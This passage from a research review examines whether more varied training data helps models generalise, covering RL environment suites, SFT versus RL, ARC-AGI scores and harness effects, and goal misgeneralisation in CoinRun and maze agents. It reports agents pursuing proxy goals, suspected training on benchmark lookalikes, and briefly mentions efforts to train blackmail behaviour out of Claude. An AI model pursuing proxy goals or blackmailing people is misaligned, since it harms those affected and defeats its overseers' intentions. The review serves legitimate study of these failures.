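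The experiment separates the effect of diversity from that of volume better than from that of coverage, because a larger collection is more likely to include something close to a held-out environment. The held-out set includes CountdownClose, DoubleStackSorting and SkyscraperPuzzle, while the collection of 256 includes CountdownEqual, SingleStackSorting and SkyscraperSumPuzzle, none of which is in the collection of 16. Judging by their names, some held-out tasks are variants of tasks in the largest collection, so part of the last improvement may come from training on similar tasks. A stricter test would remove whole families of related environments from training.

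The researchers also tried only one sequence of collections. Multiplication may be an unusually narrow first task, and training on a single richer environment might have transferred better.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments and tested on six benchmarks they had not built: four in mathematics, one in programming and one in general reasoning. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training it on the 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU hours raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points.

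In this comparison, new environments helped this model much more than further training on old data. The reason is less clear because the new data differed from the old in the number of tasks, in adaptive difficulty and in being new to the model, and any of these could have helped. The nested collections are better evidence that diversity helps, although their test is closer to the training data.

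In a second comparison, the researchers started with a model that had never had RL for reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, the copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming and general reasoning, as expected, since DeepMath contains only mathematics. But it also did better on two of the four mathematics benchmarks and about as well on the other two, although none of its environments were written to resemble them.

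Building DeepMath took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours. Zeng and colleagues call their own suite far cheaper, but they give no cost for the work of writing its 400 environments by hand.

All of these models are small, and a program can check the answer to every task. The answer that solves the problem is almost always the one that satisfies the verifier, so more environments of this kind add very few cases where the two differ.

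### The same number of problems in four environments

Another way to compare tasks with examples is to fix the number of problems and divide it differently. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did this with 20,000 programming problems written by a language model. In one training set, every problem was an induction problem, which asks for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. The other set had 5,000 problems from each of four environments:

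- induction;
- deduction, where the model reads a program and an input and works out the output;
- abduction, where it reads a program and an output and finds an input that would produce it;
- fuzzing, where it finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

Qwen3-8B Base did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks when trained on four environments than when trained on induction alone, though neither training set targeted those benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the four-environment model solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt but more when it had ten attempts. The induction-only model also got worse at medium-difficulty problems as it improved on easy ones, and training on all four environments prevented this.

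LiveCodeBench problems require writing whole programs, as induction does. The mixed set therefore had only a quarter as many problems of the most relevant kind, yet training on it lowered the LiveCodeBench score only slightly. The improvement in mathematics is harder to interpret. Working out a program's output is a calculation by hand, so deduction and abduction may be closer to mathematics than writing programs is. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that different environments help different skills. With only four environments, we can't tell whether the number of environments mattered or just which ones they added.

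Their other experiments also suggest that volume was not the main constraint. Increasing the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the original 25,000 worked better on most programming measures than using all 81,000 real ones. But for this model, the induction problems left mathematics scores about the same or slightly lower, and it took other kinds of environment to improve them.

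Difficulty mattered here too. When the researchers trained on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty, medium problems gave the best balance. Easy problems brought quick gains, but mostly on other easy problems. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so there were few correct answers to reward.

### Diminishing returns from 50 to 85 environments

If new environments help, developers will want to know when to stop building them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EnvFactory* for agents that use software tools. Each environment simulates a service, such as hotel booking, with a database and functions that the agent can call. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they automated the construction. One AI agent looks up real services and proposes a design, a second writes the code, and a third tests it and sends back errors. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as finance,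 travel and office work.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and all 85 environments, using SFT and then RL. For all three models, scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use, rose with each increase in the number of environments. The rise was larger from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns, perhaps because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones.

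That may be right, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment had contributed equally, the first step would have produced two and a half times the gain of the second. The number of training conversations may also have grown with the number of environments, in which case the experiment, unlike RLVE, doesn't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more examples.

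Comparing collections from different teams shows more clearly how little the count means by itself. The table gives scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3 for models trained on EnvFactory or on one of two rival collections, AWM and EnvScaler.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | – | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
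| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 49.0 |

AWM has six times as many environments as EnvFactory but helped least. EnvFactory helped the 4-billion-parameter model most, and EnvScaler helped the larger model most. The collections differ in how realistic the services are, how the tasks are worded and how the teams trained on them, and these differences evidently mattered more than the number of environments.

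### Agents in environments that work differently

In RLVE's held-out tasks, as in its training tasks, the model read a problem and wrote an answer. An agent in a new environment may also have to deal with unfamiliar information on the screen and unfamiliar commands. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where agents answer questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

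These are the average scores out of 100 for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
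| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Agents' scores rose by an average of 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the other environments. In 5 of the 20 cases outside the training environment, the score fell. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gained an average of 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the others.

The agents had much less trouble with harder tasks in a familiar environment. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. So the agents learned a lot from RL about the environment they trained in, but only a little that helped them in others.

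Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, which makes sense because both environments reward a well-chosen search query. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, but afterwards it searched for the important details.

Training in BabyAI instead lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think this is because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on the list. This would be a shortcut of the kind Li and Webb studied. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

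Adding a second environment did not reliably help either. An agent trained only in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, while one trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0, which is worse than with no training. The order also mattered. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher in TextCraft than agents trained in the same two environments in the reverse order.

This doesn't refute Zeng and colleagues, who used up to 256 environments rather than two. With only two, the results depend heavily on which two are chosen, while in a large collection the quirks of any one environment are less likely to dominate. Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments together and got good results in each, but that left no unfamiliar environment to test them in. None of these studies trained agents on hundreds of environments with different interfaces and then tested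 them on a new interface, which would be closer to what a deployed agent faces.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorises

The experiments so far mostly use RL, and some researchers think the training method explains much of how well a model generalises. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarised their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Models trained with SFT alone did well on familiar problems but often failed when the instructions or images changed. Models trained with SFT and then RL handled these changes better.

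This difference may arise because RL trains the model on its own answers rather than someone else's, which tends to keep it closer to its starting point. Other researchers have since found that SFT makes models forget more of their earlier abilities than RL does, and that training on mathematics carries over to other subjects better with RL than with SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the failures are mostly due to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on example answers for two tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the model pushes boxes onto targets by choosing up, down, left or right. In General Points, it uses the values of four playing cards to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. They then changed the instructions. In one version of Sokoban, the prompt told the model to write A for up, B for down, C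 for left and D for right.

The Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none with renamed moves. To find out why, Lin and colleagues set up what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but was not following the prompt's instructions about move names, which had never changed during training.

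This fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation that Shah and colleagues use, though on a very small scale. Writing "up" and writing whatever the prompt calls "up" gave the same output throughout training.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues then replaced the names of the moves with four random words in every training example, and explained the words in the prompt. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the example answers, with and without the random words. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model on Sokoban.

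| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves named A–D | Moves named with arbitrary symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 92% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

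Varying the names almost eliminated the failures on new names, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. Varying the names did not help with puzzles that had two boxes. Worked reasoning helped with those puzzles and helped somewhat, though not reliably, with new names.

The two remedies addressed different failures. Every training example with random names for the moves is a distinguishing case, because the old habit of writing "up" gives a wrong answer. The model fails the harder puzzles because it lacks the ability to solve them, and learning more names for the same four moves doesn't teach it to plan further ahead.

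The researchers could easily create distinguishing cases here because they knew exactly which part of the prompt the model was ignoring. Creating them is harder when the unwanted behaviour is something like blackmail, which Anthropic has tried to train out of Claude partly by using more varied environments.

General Points gave similar results. In the training examples, every jack, queen and king counted as 10. On prompts that set their value to 5, the Llama model scored 0% after training on answers alone and 64% after training with varied card values. When the cards included numbers above 13, which never appeared in training, it scored 2% after training on answers alone, 4% with varied card values and 80% with worked reasoning.

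Lin and colleagues also tried limiting how far SFT could move the model from its starting point. This worked better than ordinary SFT, but it helped less with new instructions than varying the instructions in training did.

The results show that SFT on good data can generalise well, and that fixed prompts partly caused the earlier failures. They are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL training on the same two tasks, with the wrong answers removed, so the SFT models were imitating a model trained with RL. The comparison also doesn't include an RL model trained with varied instructions. The RL baseline was sometimes poor, too. The Llama version solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, although it beat the best SFT model 37% to 23% on the five-card version of General Points.

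For each model, Lin and colleagues also reported the saved copy with the highest average score across the test conditions, so those conditions were not completely unseen. This could slightly inflate the scores, but it can hardly explain a rise from 0% to 92%.

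## Frontier models on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

The experiments on environments used small open models, and the researchers chose which tasks to add. Outside researchers can't choose the training data of the largest commercial models, which developers keep private, but they can invent puzzles that should be unlike anything in it. François Chollet did this in 2019 with a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

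### From grids to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to mirror the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. A typical puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

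*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, explains why the designers expected training data to help little. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and each puzzle gives too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. The puzzles require only what the paper calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist or that shapes can be symmetrical. Official scores also come from private puzzles. For several years the designers seemed to be right. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and as of March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger pretraining runs alone had therefore not been enough.

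ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what the controls do or how to complete a level, so it has to find out by playing. The first level is easy, and later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

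The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they made the private ones harder, with little overlap in how they work.

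ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cd82, a public game in which the screen shows a container and a target picture in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to realise that the container's position determines which side gets painted, then find the turns and dips that reproduce the picture. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a simulation of falling sand or a colour-filling puzzle.

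Mistakes like GPT-5.5's were common in the 160 recorded attempts. The two models mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves using the controls as if they worked the same way. Knowing many games can therefore hurt a model that settles on a resemblance too early.

Another game, ka59, has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the incorrect theory that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on the targets to fill them. The first level fitted both the right theory and the wrong one, just as training data can fit both an intended rule and a shortcut. The second level did distinguish between the two theories, but the model failed to learn from it.

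### The rise in scores

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Anthropic's new model had scored 90.4% on the same benchmark and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Competition entries ran under strict limits on computing power, so the 24% is a poor baseline for measuring progress in commercial models, but the new model still left few of the puzzles unsolved.

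ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so an agent that matched the baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

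The scores below are for private games, with the models running on ARC Prize's standard set-up:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

The first score dates from the benchmark's release in March 2026 and the last from September. Differences among the smallest scores mean little. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, in The Decoder, reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, before ARC Prize revised its human baseline.

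ARC Prize also changed the test slightly for Opus 4.8, rewording the instructions to invite models to keep notes from one move to the next (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). It did not retest the six earlier models, because of the cost. Those models might have done a little better with the new wording, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers completed each game. OpenAI estimates from published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

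### Why 99.9% is a different measurement

OpenAI announced Astra with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. Both this score and the 62.7% are genuine, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both. The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes each screen to the model and sends the model's move back to the game.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories so it can keep using them. The model's developer designs these features, so they can differ between companies.

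OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI did not change the model's training, so the whole increase came from better use of what the model had learned during the game.

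Much of the news coverage nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch story did so. This comparison changes both the model and the harness. Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both scores come from the Standard harness. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting, so the closest comparison is Astra's 54.8% at "high", although the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

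ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer picture of a model. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available. If so, the Standard harness is unfamiliar to the model, and a low score may partly reflect that. Chollet partly agrees. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings open to every customer.

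Good evidence supports his objection. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game, but left it at 0% on another game. Retaining reasoning helps much more generally. With the Provider Adapter, Astra (at its maximum setting) used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

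In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still giving the same two figures for Astra.

### What the gains owe to training data

Better harnesses explain the difference between Astra's two scores, but little of the difference between models on the Standard harness. The difference between models must come from the models themselves or from how long they reason before each move.

Longer reasoning helps. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. But with reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, more than at "low" and more than Opus 5 scored at "high". Astra could still think by writing notes to itself in its replies, but the result suggests that its lead over older models isn't just due to longer reasoning.

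Training on similar puzzles is the most contested explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the two earlier benchmarks. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks its answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that most puzzles in the private test would closely resemble some in the training data. This would be an extreme case of the environment scaling that Zeng and colleagues studied, with all the environments aimed at one benchmark.

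ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles. It is only weak evidence of training on millions of new ones, because the model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles and years of online discussion about them.

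Some competitors openly train on puzzle-like data. The team that scored 24% in 2025 trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further during the test itself. The result shows that this approach works to some extent, but not how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

Opus 5 scored almost four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic has not explained the gain. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it did.

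Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common game mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre, but acknowledges that his benchmark cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

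Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the first puzzle may not test novelty and that the second result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Kamradt is right that two puzzles can't settle the matter. The smaller overall gain on Witness is harder to dismiss, although scores on two benchmarks with different scoring methods needn't rise by the same amount. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly. He expects developers to work on the prominent benchmark first and then on increasingly unusual cases, as he says they did with programming.

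Even less information is available about Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment, without separating their effects. ARC Prize's analysis describes how Astra plays, including the compact notation it invents to track objects and plans, but does not describe its training data. The foundation's policy is to discount gains from training on lookalike games "to the extent possible", but it has no way to find such games in the training data of a closed model that it accesses through an API.

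ARC-AGI-3 therefore remains what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift. The private games are new and differ from the public ones, but whether they still differ much from the latest models' training data is unknown.

The scores are a good reason not to assume that a current failure is permanent. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* said that even the latest reasoning models had "limited ability to cover novel domains", but within six months a model was solving most of the benchmark's private games. The scores are only weak evidence that a larger volume of data caused the improvement, because model size, RL, the choice of training tasks and test-time reasoning may all have changed between models. Separating these effects would take an experiment like the one Zeng and colleagues ran on small models, and only the developers have the data and computing power to run one on frontier models.

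## Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun and maze games

Outsiders can't control a frontier model's training data, but in a simple video game researchers can decide what every training level contains, and so how often a proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

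The researchers trained an agent with RL on 100,000 levels with different layouts, always placing the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on all 100,000 levels, so the variety of layouts did not separate the two goals. It did make the agent competent, whereas an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail when the layout changes. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent without robust skills can't pursue any goal in a new level. Diversity that builds skills without separating the goals can turn a capability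 failure into goal misgeneralisation.

### Moving the coin in some of the training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a small share of the levels. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of levels, agents ran past it much less often, and higher shares reduced this further.

An agent that always goes right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. It had apparently learned something about coins, but too little to change its route in most levels.

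Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. When the coin was always at the end, their agent also learned to go to the end, and its score hardly changed when they made the coin invisible. So a pool a thousand times larger didn't prevent the failure, although the two teams' agents also differed in other ways.

Shah and colleagues then varied the coin's position instead of changing a fixed share of levels. They trained an agent on coins scattered over the last 20% of each level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere, including places far to the left of any coin in training. The training data needed enough variation to make following the coin worthwhile, but it didn't have to include every position.

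Varied training helped less in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues tested. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, agents did better on mazes with the cheese in a random place, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

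### Working out which goal the agent has learned

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be trying to go right or trying to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent also had a critic, a second part that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The agent's two parts had therefore learned different proxies from training on the same levels.

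A developer who is wrong about which proxy an agent has learned may add training levels that don't help. For example, adding walls halfway along the level, with the coin still at the end, would teach an agent not to stop at walls but wouldn't correct an agent that always goes right.

In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the researchers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training data fit both goals.

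Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for distinguishing an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is incapable. The test compares how well the agent's path is predicted by assuming it is heading for some goal and by assuming it is reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. They tried it on scripted paths in a small grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path to the goal's old location, and 7% for a memorised route that turned into random movement when the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the evidence comes from interventions such as the permeable wall.

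### When distinguishing cases are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use mathematics to study how far below 2% the share of levels can fall and still make such a difference. They consider an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its moves, and a scoring system that runs from 0 to 1.

They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a fixed amount, C, short of the best possible score on the intended goal. The theory needs three other quantities, shown here with example values:

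| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of training levels that are distinguishing | 0.001 |
| β | Share of deployment levels that are distinguishing | 0.9 |
| C | Minimum shortfall of a harmful proxy-following policy on a distinguishing level | 0.5 |
| ε | How far a policy's average training score can fall below the best possible and still count as near-optimal | 0.01 |

The tolerance ε is there because real training stops at a good policy, rarely at the best one.

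Theorem 1 says that if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that follows the proxy goal perfectly and still counts as near-optimal in training. To prove it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere and falls more than C short on every distinguishing level. On non-distinguishing levels it has no shortfall at all, by definition. On distinguishing levels its shortfall can't exceed 1, because scores run from 0 to 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore:

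(1 − α) × 0 + α × (shortfall on distinguishing levels) ≤ α ≤ ε

In deployment, the same policy's average shortfall is:

(1 − β) × 0 + β × (shortfall on distinguishing levels) > β × C

With the example values, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 in training, which is a tenth of the tolerance, but more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows that this policy could pass training, but it does not estimate how likely training is to find it. That likelihood depends on the learning method's built-in biases, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal when α is larger than ε.

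### What more levels of the same kind can change

Drawing more levels from the same distribution leaves α unchanged, because α is a share. A policy that follows the proxy therefore still loses at most about 0.001 on average, whether a developer trains on a thousand levels or a million. This is an inference from the theorem, not a result in the paper.

More levels could still help in two ways. First, they supply a larger number of distinguishing levels, even if the proportion stays the same. When α is 0.001, a set of a thousand levels has a 37% chance of containing no distinguishing level, while a set of a million will contain about a thousand. Second, more levels could let training get closer to the best possible score, which makes ε smaller. The policy in the proof falls more than α × C = 0.0005 short of that score in training, so it no longer counts as near-optimal once ε is 0.0005 or less,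 a twentieth of the tolerance in the example.

Alternatively, the developer could keep ε at 0.01 and raise α to 0.02, which also rules out the policy. (The 2% figure matches CoinRun's only by coincidence.) Changing one level in fifty may be much easier than making training twenty times more exact. Even without cases that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, more varied data can favour the intended goal by making the proxy harder to learn, as larger vocabularies did for Li and Webb's models.

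Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments fits this reasoning. An agent in a small grid world earned a point for every apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into it. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them in 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

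The short episodes contained some evidence about the right goal, because the agents sometimes ate apples and were never rewarded for a shield. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million short episodes, by which point its performance had stopped changing. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The agents therefore needed training in a new kind of situation, since even a very large number of short episodes had not been enough.

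### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

A developer can raise α by hand only if they know which levels are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find such levels without knowing the proxy goal. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that always moves to the right has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level, but high regret when the coin is somewhere else.

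In minimax expected regret training, an adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the agent's average regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that maximum as low as possible. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where the agent misses it, until the agent learns to seek it.

Theorem 2 says that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment. The proof has three steps:

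1. A perfect policy can respond to each level separately, so it has no regret on any level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of this has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The mixture of levels in deployment can't produce more regret than the worst mixture, so regret in deployment is also at most ε.

With the example values, the agent would fall short by at most 0.01 in deployment, compared with more than 0.45 for the policy in Theorem 1. It doesn't matter how rare distinguishing levels are in the original training data, because the adversary chooses its own mixture of levels.

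The guarantee applies only to levels the adversary can choose, and it weakens the further the adversary falls short of the worst mixture of levels. It can also weaken if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, since even the best policy may then have some regret.

A simpler adversary that selects the levels with the lowest scores could choose mazes in which walls block the way to the cheese. Every agent scores zero on those mazes, so there is nothing to learn from them. They also produce no regret, so an adversary that selects for regret doesn't choose them. When the researchers trained agents against the lowest-score adversary, the agents didn't become competent on any levels.

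### Random sampling and regret in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games where a mouse moves through a maze. In each, they trained agents on a mix of ordinary and distinguishing levels, then tested them on distinguishing levels.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish are together in ordinary levels and usually apart in distinguishing ones. Only the cheese earns reward, and touching either ends the episode.
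- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. The standard method, domain randomisation, generates new random levels from the mixture in every round of training. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay estimates the agent's regret on random levels, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could copy features of existing distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

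With random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training mixture. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, but in distinguishing ones they pursued the proxy goal, reaching the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

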